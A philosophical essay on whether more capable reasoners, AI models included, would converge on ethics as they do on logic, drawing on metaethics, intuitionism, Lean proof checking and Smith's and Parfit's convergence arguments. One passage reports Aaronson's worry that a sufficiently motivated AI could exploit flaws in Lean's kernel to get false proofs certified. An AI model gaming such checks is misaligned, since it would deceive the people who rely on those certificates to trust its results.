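# Would more capable reasoners converge on ethics as they converge on logic?

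## The question and the ideas it depends on

Moral convergence is the tendency of different reasoners to reach the same answers about right and wrong as their ability, information and time for reflection increase. Logic is the usual standard of comparison. Two people who disagree about whether a conclusion follows from its premises can normally go through the steps together until one of them finds a mistake. Philosophers have long disputed whether ethics works the same way. The dispute belongs to metaethics, which studies what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true and how anyone could know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) cites an early example, the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who observed that one person thinks good what another thinks bad and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature.

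Artificial intelligence makes this dispute practical. If more capable reasoners tend to agree about ethics, and agreement is a sign that they are right, a system that reasons better than any person might be a guide to ethics. If they don't tend to agree, the system's verdicts reflect the starting point its training happened to give it, and greater ability may only make it better at defending them. Lu, in *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), takes roughly the second view of present systems, arguing that what people call AI ethics is an extension of the ethics of the engineers who choose a product's values. Lu also expects that a superintelligence, a system that outperforms every human, would be better than people at moral reasoning. It could rid itself of framing effects (changes of verdict caused by wording alone), compare many ethical theories at once and log its own decisions to find inconsistencies.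 Yet Lu expects it to adopt moral frameworks different from human ones. The two predictions are compatible because "better" here mostly means more consistent and more thorough.

### One promise, five questions

Marta has promised to help a friend carry a sofa at noon. On the way she passes a stranger who has dropped a folder of papers in the rain. If she stops to help, she will save the stranger an afternoon of reprinting, but her friend will be alone with the sofa when the van leaves. Is it wrong for Marta to break her promise?

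Suppose that Ivo thinks it is. Internal consistency depends only on whether his judgments fit together and stay the same when something irrelevant in the question changes. He is inconsistent if his answer changes because the stranger is given a name, or because someone asks whether stopping is "acceptable" rather than whether it is "wrong". We can demand consistency of him without assuming that there are moral truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains that R. M. Hare took moral judgments to be a kind of prescription, closer to commands than to reports, and still held that anyone who calls an act wrong must condemn every relevantly similar act, whoever does it and wherever. But consistency puts few limits on what a person values. The same encyclopedia's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) discusses an ideally coherent Caligula, whom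 Sharon Street and other philosophers in the tradition of David Hume think is conceivable. This Caligula values the greatest possible suffering, makes no mistake in working out what follows, and so would not help with either the sofa or the papers.

Agreement takes at least two reasoners, and it means only that they give the same verdict. Lena also thinks that Marta should keep her promise, but her reason is that the harm to the friend of missing the van would outweigh the value of the papers. Ivo thinks that promises bind regardless. If the papers were a little more valuable, Lena would change her verdict and Ivo would not. People can also agree without being consistent. If the same change of wording reverses both of their verdicts, they still agree with each other, but each has contradicted their own earlier verdict.

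Once some of the reasoners are machines, agreement with human opinion needs a separate term, because machines can agree with human opinion without agreeing with each other. If most people in one country think Marta may stop and most people in another think she may not, two AI systems that each match the majority where their developers live will disagree, even though each agrees with human opinion about as well as any system could. Machines could also agree among themselves on an answer that hardly any human accepts. That would not show that the machines were wrong, since majorities have been wrong before, as when they accepted slavery.

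The question also depends on the idea of truth. A diamond would still be made of carbon if everyone believed otherwise, but it would be worth less if everyone thought it was worth less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses this contrast to explain what makes a fact objective. If the wrongness of breaking a promise is like the diamond's composition rather than its price, a person could be right about Marta even if everyone else disagreed. He could even reach the right answer by tossing a coin, without having a consistent view of promises or intending to keep any.

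Being moved to act is also different from making a moral judgment. Ivo might judge that stopping is wrong and still stop if he were in Marta's place. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must feel at least some motivation not to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), their opponents point to people so depressed, weak-willed or evil that their sincere moral judgments don't motivate them at all. Marta may also keep her promise out of habit, without any opinion on whether stopping is wrong. Similarly, an AI system that gives a good answer in conversation may not act accordingly when someone gives it a task. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, is about what a system pursues and leaves open what it would conclude about ethics.

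Discussions of the long-term future often depend on several of these things at once. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether humanity will reach moral convergence that is "widespread, accurate, and motivational". Each adjective adds a requirement, since people could all agree on a mistaken view, or all hold the correct view without being motivated to act on it.

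### What the theories of ethics lead one to expect

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. (Some philosophers use the term more loosely and leave out the independence.) On this view, "Marta ought to keep her promise" reports a fact, much as "Nyx is a black cat" does, a comparison taken from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Convergence then looks natural, since people who investigate the same facts ought to approach the same answers, but this also assumes that people can discover the facts. David Wiggins supplied a premise of this kind: "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence." Realists can reject it, but few want to reject it altogether, because moral facts that nobody could ever discover would be of little interest. Many settle for the modest claim that people can know some moral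 facts in good conditions. Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, also points out that the realist asserts that there are objective moral truths, not that all moral truths are objective. Torture might be objectively wrong even if there is no determinate answer about whether Marta ought to keep her promise.

Moral error theory holds that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts, but that none of these claims is true because there are no moral facts. Error theorists view morality roughly as atheists view religion. J. L. Mackie, the theory's best-known defender, thought that moral codes reflect ways of life. On his view, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. If he is right, we would expect moral agreement to depend on how similarly people live, since there are no moral facts for them to converge on. If error theory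 is correct, perfect reasoners might still converge on the theory itself. They would then deny both that it is wrong for Marta to stop and that she has any duty to help the stranger, so their agreement would give no moral guidance.

Expressivists think that a moral judgment expresses an attitude, such as disapproval or a plan for how to act, rather than describing a fact. A. J. Ayer's early version compared "Stealing money is wrong" to saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Later expressivists gave more elaborate accounts, and Simon Blackburn has tried to show why people may still speak of moral truth. On this view, two people who disagree about Marta have attitudes that cannot both be satisfied, because one favors her keeping the promise and the other favors her stopping. Better reasoning would still remove much disagreement, because many moral disputes rest on mistaken beliefs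 about consequences and some rest on conflicts within a person's own attitudes. How much disagreement would remain depends on how similar people's attitudes were to begin with.

Constructivists hold that moral truths exist but depend on what rational agents would agree to, or on what follows from an agent's own practical standpoint. They disagree sharply about convergence. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, argues that anyone who reflects properly on what it is to act for reasons will arrive at the same moral principles, so Caligula must have made a mistake somewhere. Street, in the Humean tradition, argues that an agent's reasons depend on the values the agent starts with, so different agents may agree, but reason does not guarantee that they will.

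MacAskill and Moorhouse are pessimistic about convergence if realism is false. They say ethics has many "free parameters". Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters have to decide exactly what sort of experience is best, and without a moral fact to find, there is little reason to expect different methods of reflection to reach the same answer. This seems right about fine details, which may matter a great deal to someone who wants the best possible future. It is less persuasive about broad questions, such as whether a promise counts for anything at all, because creatures who depend on one another have a use for promises whatever else they value. In later work, Street has explored the related idea that ethics could be objective, even with no moral facts independent of agents, if every agent faced the same problem and morality were the best solution to it.

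Whether there are moral truths and whether reasoners would converge are separate questions, although ordinary moral thinking tends to join them. *An Alternative to Relativism* gives the name "convergentism" to the common-sense view that moral beliefs can be true or false, that the true ones are true for everybody, and that everyone would converge on the truth under ideal conditions. One can accept the first two claims and reject the third. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, an online essay about what goals to give advanced AI, illustrates the separation with pairs of philosophers. A Kantian who rejects realism and a realist who identifies moral facts with natural ones could both expect all humans to reach the same ideals on reflection. A Humean and a different kind of realist could both expect human values to differ permanently, and disagree only about whether one set of values is nonetheless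 true.

Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, uses the name "Convergence Thesis" for the widely held claim that if there are fundamental moral disagreements, then moral realism is false. Fundamental disagreements are ones that would survive among people who are rational, open to new evidence and fully informed of the non-moral facts. Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't allow us to infer realism from agreement, which is the inference that matters for anyone impressed by a group of machines that share a single view of Marta.

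Inferring moral facts from agreement is unsafe because agreement has many other possible causes. A thousand copies of one program agree even when they are wrong. People who grew up with the same prejudice also agree, and more reflection may not dislodge the prejudice if they reason from it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the end of a moral dispute is no special evidence for moral facts if a theory like Mackie's explains both the disputes that persist and the ones that have ended. This applies to slavery, which some realists cite because it was once intensely debated and is now much less controversial. Agreement is weaker evidence when the reasoners were likely to agree anyway, so agreement among students of one teacher is weaker evidence than agreement among people from unconnected traditions. Agreement among language models is also weaker evidence because they learn from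 much of the same text.

The essay on moral epistemology goes further and treats the question of moral truth as making no practical difference. It proposes finding out what people would accept after hearing all the arguments, and leaving the rest alone. That is reasonable advice for someone designing a procedure that people of every philosophical persuasion could live with. But it does not help a person whose considered judgment about Marta differs from a machine's and who has to decide whether to defer, because she needs to know what the machine's judgment is evidence of.

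### What a "more capable" language model is

A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text and then, through further training, to answer questions and carry out tasks. In the first stage, developers give it a vast amount of text, most of it written by people, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In doing so, it picks up much of what people have written about promises. The later stage, called post-training, shapes the answers it gives. In one method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers train the language model towards answers that score well. In another, a model criticises or grades answers against written principles. A third uses automatic checks, such as testing whether code runs properly or whether the answer to a sum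 is correct. Developers usually combine these methods. A program can't check whether Marta acted wrongly as it can check a sum, so on moral questions the training signal comes mainly from human writing, human approval and principles that people chose.

Lu concludes from this kind of training that present models do not reason morally at all. Lu argues that they predict the next token in a moral sentence and do not work out for themselves which principles they should follow. This fairly describes the first stage of training, but it does not establish Lu's conclusion. The same description fits a model that writes out a correct proof, and the proof is still correct. Researchers have to test whether a model's moral answers are consistent and whether they change for good reasons.

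In such tests, "more capable" can mean that a model is larger, with more adjustable numbers, or that it took more computation to train. Researchers often group size and training computation together as "scale" and use it as a rough stand-in for ability. "More capable" can also mean that a model works through more intermediate steps before it answers, so the same model becomes more capable when its user allows it longer. Or it can mean that a model scores higher on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with an agreed way of marking them. These measures often rise together, but a newer small model can outscore an older large one because its developers had better data or better post-training. So if newer models agree more about Marta, their size may have nothing to do with it.

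None of these measures is the same as what philosophers call ideal reflection, which is reasoning with full information, unlimited time and no errors of inference. Longer reasoning comes closest, but it adds time without adding information, and a model can use the extra time to defend its first answer. People who write moral benchmarks usually take the correct answers from human judges, so a higher score shows only that a model has come closer to human opinion.

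## How far reasoners converge on logic and mathematics

Able reasoners mostly agree about logic, as people who compare it with ethics usually assume, but their agreement is about whether a conclusion follows from given premises by given rules. They can still disagree about which premises and rules to adopt, and some of the best mathematicians of the twentieth century quarrelled bitterly over this.

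### One proof under two sets of rules

A number is rational if it is a fraction of two whole numbers, such as 3/4, and irrational otherwise. The square root of 2 is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* gives a well-known proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational.

Let c be √2 raised to the power √2. Either c is rational or it is irrational. If c is rational, it is already an example of an irrational number raised to an irrational power giving a rational result. If c is irrational, then c raised to the power √2 is an example, because multiplying the exponents gives √2 raised to the power √2 × √2, which is √2 squared, or 2. So an example exists in either case.

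The step that begins "Either c is rational" uses the law of excluded middle, the rule that for every statement, either it or its negation holds. Intuitionists don't accept this as a general rule. They follow the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that mathematics is a creation of the human mind and that a mathematical object exists only if someone can construct it. On this view, a proof of "P or Q" must include a proof of P or a proof of Q, and a proof that something exists must give a way of finding it. The argument about c gives two candidates but no way to tell which one works.

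Classical mathematicians accept excluded middle and intuitionists do not. An intuitionist can still confirm that, given excluded middle, every step of the classical proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational is correct. The two also agree on most of what the proof establishes. Suppose there is no example of such a power. Then c, which is √2 raised to the power √2, must be irrational, because otherwise it would be an example. But then c raised to the power √2 is an example, since it equals 2, and this contradicts the supposition. An intuitionist accepts all of this and concludes that it is impossible for there to be no example. She does not accept the further step to "there is an example".

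The theorem that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational doesn't need excluded middle, although people often cite its most famous proof to show that mathematics does, as Mathematics and Computation's *Constructive gem* (2009) points out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* gives an example that avoids excluded middle, which is √2 raised to the power log₂ 9. Because √2 is 2 to the power ½, the result is the square root of 9, which is 3. The exponent log₂ 9 is irrational, because if it were a fraction p/q, then 2 to the power p would equal 9 to the power q, and an even number can't equal an odd one. So classical mathematicians and intuitionists can both accept the theorem and still disagree about its most famous proof.

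### What a proof checker settles

A machine can decide whether a proof follows the rules. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. Its kernel checks every step against fixed rules. Lean can also list the axioms that a proof uses. Lean derives excluded middle, for instance, from an axiom called Classical.choice, so an intuitionist who finds that axiom on the list can set the proof aside without disputing the check. *Intuitionism and constructive logic* (Paulson, 2021) says that many users of proof assistants, particularly Coq, try to write proofs that an intuitionist would accept.

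Lean's list of axioms for a theorem shows what the proof used, which may be more than the theorem needs. *The Footprint Moved*, Artificial Wasteland's test of 26 Lean files, includes a one-line theorem about even numbers whose list gained the axiom Classical.choice after a Lean update, although nobody had changed the file. The update had replaced a supporting proof in Lean's library with another that used the axiom.

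Checks of this kind now matter a great deal, because AI systems produce proofs faster than people can read them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results at once. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that they included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is hard to find an answer even slightly better than the one a standard approximation method provides. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, never doubted that the conjecture was true, but many of her colleagues did. She found the paper "impossible to read" without help from AI, and a day after the release apparently nobody understood the proof. It did come with a Lean certificate, a formal version that Lean has checked.

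The following month OpenAI's system disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about polytopes, the many-dimensional relatives of cubes and pyramids. The conjecture says that the number of edges you need to walk along to get from one corner of a polytope to another never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of dimensions and flat sides. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle it. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, writes that before the disproof some researchers expected the conjecture to be true, others expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way. She had not looked at the proof herself, but she believed the result because it had a Lean certificate.

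Experts with conflicting hunches converged on one answer before they understood the reasons for it. It would be hard to find a moral dispute that ended this way.

Different AI systems have also proved the same theorem. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in late November Anthropic and OpenAI released Lean-checked proofs of a 1979 conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, within hours of each other. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table by multiplying and adding entries. Both proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate it in a number of operations that is polynomial in the table's size. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) compares the minimum numbers of operations that the proofs establish. Both minimums are exponentials, but the exponent grows like the 4/3 power of the logarithm of the table's size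 in Anthropic's proof and like the 5/4 power in OpenAI's. These results don't conflict, because a calculation that needs at least the larger number of operations also needs at least the smaller. The systems' agreement adds little to our confidence, because Lean has checked each proof separately. If two AI systems agreed about Marta, we would have no such check and would have to rely much more on their agreement.

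### What the certificate leaves open

Lean checks a proof against the statement its user wrote, which may not be the one the user meant. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so someone who writes the theorem for natural numbers and forgets to exclude zero has written something false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the statement as well-formed, although it has no correct proof.

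A mathematician who knows Lean would notice that mistake at once. Other statements are harder to inspect. When the Xena Project's post appeared, a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions to state it. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

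The formal proof can also differ from the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examined OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and found that the Lean proof did not match the written argument. A Lean proof of the right statement still establishes that statement, but it does not show that the written argument is correct, so readers may learn a faulty argument.

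Lean itself can have bugs. Aaronson (2026) discusses this risk in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, which covers Anthropic's 17.4-million-line Lean proof of that hypothesis about how the prime numbers are distributed. He notes that kernel bugs have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit the remaining flaws. He also notes that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one have failed. The retractions are too few to prove much. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, and a sign error led to the retraction of three papers, all without it. Three papers picked at random from the release would all lack Lean code about one time in six.

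Several independently written kernels can check the same proof, which is a better reason for confidence. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four that now come with Lean in addition to the official one. Anthropic's Claude, under close human supervision, wrote one of them and proved it consistent. But that proof assumes that a version of set theory is consistent, and the official kernel checked the proof. More kernels make a programming mistake less likely to go unnoticed, but they can't remove the assumption about set theory.

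A Lean certificate shows that a theorem is true if Lean's axioms and rules are sound, and that assumption is substantial. ZFC is the standard list of axioms for set theory, on which mathematicians can build nearly all of ordinary mathematics. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) compares Lean with a stronger theory, which adds to ZFC an axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, infinities so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. The paper shows that for a large class of statements about numbers and sets of numbers, Lean can prove exactly what this stronger theory can.

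### Disputes that ability has not ended

Greater ability and more reflection remove mistakes. In the Wason selection task, a well-known psychological experiment, educated people often fail to infer "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Pluralism* notes that they later judge their earlier answers wrong. People who hold up logic as a model for ethics have this convergence in mind.

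Brouwer's dispute with David Hilbert was different. Neither man lacked ability or information, yet their quarrel grew fierce. Hilbert had become famous partly for proving that certain mathematical objects exist by showing that their non-existence would be contradictory. When he published one such proof in 1890, Paul Gordan replied, "That is not Mathematics. That is Theology." Brouwer later objected to non-constructive proofs of this kind, although he had used one to prove a celebrated theorem. Hermann Weyl, one of Hilbert's students, sided with Brouwer, at least for a while.

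Most mathematicians went on using Hilbert's methods, although no one had found an invalid step in Brouwer's reasoning. Giving up excluded middle weakens some theorems. Classical mathematicians can prove, for example, that every non-empty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound, while constructive mathematicians have to add a condition on the set. Someone who wants every existence proof to provide a method for finding the object may consider the weaker theorems acceptable. In 1930 Brouwer's student Arend Heyting published axioms for intuitionistic logic. They let anyone check what follows in it, which made the dispute much clearer but did not settle it.

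Paraconsistent logicians reject a different rule, shared by classical and intuitionistic logic, that everything follows from a contradiction. The usual argument for the rule starts by supposing that it is raining and also not raining. Since it is raining, either it is raining or the moon is made of cheese. But it is not raining, so the moon is made of cheese. Many paraconsistent logicians reject the last step. If a sentence can be both true and false, "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese" can be true because it is raining, even though it is also not raining, and then nothing follows about the moon. Dialetheists, who think that some contradictions are true, have an obvious motive for adopting such a logic. Someone who thinks that no contradiction could be true will see little reason to give up such a useful step.

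Beall and Restall (2005) defend a careful version of the idea that people who disagree about logic are talking about different things. Their view, called logical pluralism, is that there is more than one correct logic. They start from the common definition that an argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every case in which its premises are true. But "case" can mean several things. If a case is a complete and consistent way for the world to be, classical logic results. If cases can be incomplete, excluded middle may fail, and if they can be inconsistent, a contradiction no longer implies everything. Each logic is then correct for its own kind of case. If Beall and Restall are right, much of the disagreement would disappear once everyone said which kind of case they meant.

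Opponents of Beall and Restall want an argument to count as valid only if it holds in all cases. Beall and Restall reply that perhaps no argument would then be valid except "A, therefore A". The philosopher Graham Priest disagrees, arguing that "P and Q" guarantees P simply because of what "and" means. Keefe, in *What logical pluralism cannot be*, instead attacks Beall and Restall's starting point, arguing that the different readings of "case" are not all acceptable ways of making "follows from" precise. There could also be a correct account of validity that nobody can discover by thinking about the word "valid", just as nobody could discover what water is made of by thinking about the word "water".

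Pluralism fits the dispute over c fairly well, since intuitionist and classical mathematicians want different things from a proof that something exists. It fits the dispute with dialetheists less well. A dialetheist thinks that some contradictions are true in the actual world, and a classical logician doesn't answer her by saying that he had only consistent cases in mind. Pluralists and their opponents also disagree about logic, so pluralism adds a dispute even if it resolves others.

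Mathematicians face a similar choice over axioms. Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers (all the points on a continuous line) than whole numbers, though both are infinite. The continuum hypothesis is that no set has a size strictly between the two. Kurt Gödel showed that the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen later showed that they cannot prove it. Both results assume that the axioms are consistent. So even a much more capable AI could not settle the hypothesis from those axioms. Any competent reasoner can check these results and agree with them, but the results don't determine whether to add an axiom that decides the question.

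Set theorists argue about which axioms to accept, often by comparing what different axioms would imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* sets out W. Hugh Woodin's case that the hypothesis is false, a parallel case that it is true, and the view that the question has no answer. Woodin later came to think the hypothesis is true. His change of mind may be progress, since people can have good reasons for choosing an axiom. But if he had proved the hypothesis false, he could not reasonably have changed his mind without finding a mistake in the proof.

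### Persuading the tortoise

All these people share enough rules to argue with each other. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), Lewis Carroll imagined someone who doesn't. Achilles wants the tortoise to accept that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to each other. His premises are that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that the two sides are equal to the same thing. The tortoise grants both premises but says he does not yet accept that if they are true, the conclusion must be true.

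Achilles asks the tortoise to accept that as well, and the tortoise agrees once Achilles has written it down as a third premise. The tortoise then asks why he should accept the conclusion now. Achilles answers that if all three premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise grants this too, as a fourth premise, and asks the same question again. Months later Achilles is still writing, with more than a thousand steps in his notebook, and the tortoise still hasn't accepted the conclusion.

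The usual moral, given in Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox*, is that one has to grant modus ponens as a rule of inference before one can prove anything. Modus ponens takes us from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". Adding "if P then Q" to the premises is no substitute for drawing the conclusion. Philosophers agree on little beyond this. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the introduction to a collection of papers on the story, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that no solution has won general acceptance in over 120 years, and that many scholars doubt Carroll had a specific purpose in writing it.

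The point also applies to machines. Lean's programmers built its rules of inference into the kernel, which carries them out. If they had only listed descriptions of the rules among its axioms, Lean could not prove anything.

The tortoise's refusal should not make anyone doubt that the two sides of the triangle are equal, because he offers no reason for it and no other way of reasoning. Likewise, we learn nothing about ethics from someone who grants that breaking a promise is always wrong and that Marta would break her promise by stopping, but won't conclude that it would be wrong for her to stop. This gives only limited support to the hope for moral convergence, because the coherent Caligula, unlike the tortoise, draws every inference correctly and starts from different values. In that respect he is closer to Brouwer, although Brouwer shared far more with his opponents than Caligula shares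 with anyone who wants to help with the sofa.

### The standard this sets for ethics

Derivations can be separated from starting points in physics as well as in pure mathematics. *Autonomous formalisation of finite-dimensional quantum mechanics grounded in axiomatic foundations* (Koppens, 2026) describes an AI system that translated a standard textbook into Lean. The system received the book, a mathematical foundation and the postulates of quantum mechanics, which are the theory's basic physical assumptions. It translated 505 of the 509 items it was meant to cover and fixed 24 mistakes in the textbook. The library it produced keeps the postulates separate from the mathematics. The system did not have to work out whether the postulates were true, which is a matter for experiments.

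Someone could attempt the same with Ivo's and Lena's principles. Ivo's principle that promises bind whatever the consequences implies that Marta must not stop. Lena's principle that Marta should do whatever causes less harm implies that the answer depends on how the trouble for the friend compares with the loss of the papers. Ivo and Lena could check both derivations and agree about them. A proof checker might even find that one of them holds contradictory principles.

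The hard part would be writing the principles down. Two people might use the same words but disagree about whether Marta's promise included an unspoken exception for emergencies, or whether an afternoon of reprinting counts as harm, and how much. The mis-stated version of Fermat's theorem involved a similar mismatch, but ethics has no agreed library of definitions that people could use to find the mistake.

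It would be unfair to expect more agreement in ethics than there is in logic. If capable reasoners agreed about what follows from each moral principle but still disagreed about some of the principles, ethics would resemble logic in kind. How closely would depend on how much the remaining disputes affected the answers. In mathematics, such disputes often have little effect. Intuitionists and classical mathematicians both accept that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational, and most working mathematicians never need to decide about the continuum hypothesis. By contrast, Ivo's and Lena's principles give different verdicts as soon as the papers are worth a little more. Marta also has to decide whether to stop, whereas a mathematician can prove one theorem with a disputed axiom and another without it, and publish both.

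## Would ideal reasoners agree about ethics?

Ivo, who puts promises first, and Lena, who weighs harms, can agree about what follows from each principle and still disagree about which to accept. Suppose both learn every relevant fact, correct every faulty inference and think for as long as they like. Some philosophers expect they would then agree about Marta. A few have built this expectation into the meaning of moral words, so on their view nothing would be right or wrong if such reasoners still disagreed.

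In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth argued that to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would disapprove of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine them all vividly. He has no special interest in Marta's friend or in the stranger, no passions that would bias him towards either, and no inconsistent reactions. Otherwise he is a normal human being. Firth described the observer without moral terms because defining him as someone who approves of the right things would make the analysis circular. But if two such observers could react differently to Marta's act, it would be neither right nor wrong on Firth's analysis.

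Richard Brandt thought people could agree on the facts and still disagree about ethics. In *Hopi Ethics* (1954), he described Hopi children in Arizona who played so roughly with captured birds that the birds often died, while the adults did not object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as a belief that birds feel no pain or are rewarded after death, but found none. The adults apparently knew what other Americans knew about birds but were less troubled by the harm to them. Michele Moody-Adams later objected that an outsider can hardly rule out every difference of belief about what such an act means. Her objection is fair, but it also makes it very hard to refute the claim that all moral disagreement rests on some other disagreement. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt asked which of a person's own desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure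 to the facts, and he accepted that the answer might differ from person to person.

### Smith's fully rational agents

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) gives the best-known argument that rational people would want the same things. *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* (Strandberg 2024) describes the problem as three claims that are plausible separately but apparently incompatible: moral judgments express beliefs about objective facts, moral judgments motivate people, and beliefs cannot motivate anyone by themselves. Smith's solution is that a moral belief is a belief about what we would want if we were fully rational. Someone who believes he would want to do something if he were fully rational, but has no desire to do it, is failing by a standard he accepts.

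1. If it is right for Marta to keep her promise, then anyone in her circumstances has a reason to keep it, whatever they happen to want.
2. People have a reason to do something only if they would want themselves to do it if they were fully rational.
3. So it can be right for Marta to keep her promise only if all fully rational people would want themselves to keep it in her circumstances.
4. Moral argument tends to produce agreement, and the best explanation is that better reasoning leads people towards the same desires.
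5. So we have some grounds for thinking that fully rational people would converge, and that some acts really are right.

Whether fully rational people would agree about ethics depends largely on what "fully rational" means. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, explains that Smith took most of his account from Bernard Williams. On this account, a fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly, which includes using imagination and working out what would satisfy a vague aim, such as having an entertaining evening. Smith adds that the person is not depressed or apathetic and wants her desires to be coherent and justified. None of these conditions specifies what she must desire. If they did, agreement would be guaranteed but uninteresting, since we could call Caligula irrational simply for liking cruelty.

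"Want the same things" is also ambiguous. If two people both want the same one of them to have the larger slice of cake, they want the same outcome, but they don't want the same thing for themselves. Smith means agreement about what people want for themselves. Sobel adds that the level of detail matters. Perhaps all rational agents want to live a good life, but agreement that general wouldn't settle the dispute between Ivo and Lena, who already agree that Marta should act well. At a much more specific level, it would be remarkable if all rational agents wanted to hear one particular Rolling Stones album played loudly.

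Smith thinks rational people can have different tastes in drinks. He treats a taste as part of a person's circumstances, so a beer drinker and a wine drinker can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to go to the wine bar. Sobel considers this a strength of the theory, but not every preference works this way. Allan Gibbard, whom Sobel quotes, dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even if he came to want to be. Gibbard calls preferences of the second sort ideals. Rational people would have to agree on which of their preferences were ideals and on the ideals themselves. Smith's theory requires this agreement even for ideals that have little to do with morality. For example, a person may want to dress fashionably even in a future in which he no longer cares about it, without thinking that anyone else must.

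Sobel also rejects the requirement that rational agents converge. As Smith's book states it, if they diverged, nobody would have a reason to do anything, even to avoid pain. This is hard to believe, because someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla seems to have a reason to choose it, whatever other rational beings would want. The objection is less damaging to a claim about moral reasons alone, because we expect moral reasons to apply even to people who would rather ignore them. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, notes that his earlier book moved from a plausible claim about moral desirability to a claim about desirability in general.

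Smith now also thinks that the book's case for expecting convergence fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each uses reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Each studies the other's premises and finds grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who judges them by principles that people could justify to one another. Reflective equilibrium can only be as good as the judgments that go into it, so Smith needs to say which of the two began from credible premises. He can't choose the one who reaches the moral truth, because the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish that there is a moral truth. In 1994 he blamed such deadlocks on group-think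 or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he could not identify either without first assuming which moral conclusions were correct.

### Parfit's prediction

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit predicted that nearly all of us would have similar normative beliefs if we all knew the relevant non-normative facts, shared the same normative concepts, had thought carefully about the arguments and were free of distorting influences. This prediction, which he called the Convergence Claim, is about beliefs rather than desires. *Nietzsche's Mountain* (2017), a chapter of the book's third volume, returns to it. Unlike Smith, Parfit did not think that agreement would make the beliefs true. But he thought that we recognise moral truths by intuition, and that if equally able people had conflicting intuitions even in ideal conditions, we would have strong reasons to doubt our own.

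Friedrich Nietzsche is a difficult case for Parfit because he sometimes denied that suffering is bad in itself and even suggested that it may be good. Parfit replies that Nietzsche did not believe this for most of his life, and attributes the belief to a distorting influence. In T. R. Edward's summary, Nietzsche suffered a great deal, and thinking that suffering is good in itself helped him to cope.

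That may be true of Nietzsche, but someone could reverse the argument and say that comfortable professors overrate the badness of suffering because they have had so little of it. To fairly call an influence distorting, we need to identify it as such without looking at the conclusion it leads to. We can do this with exhaustion or a bribe. A painful life is harder to classify, because it gives a person both a motive for self-deception and evidence about pain.

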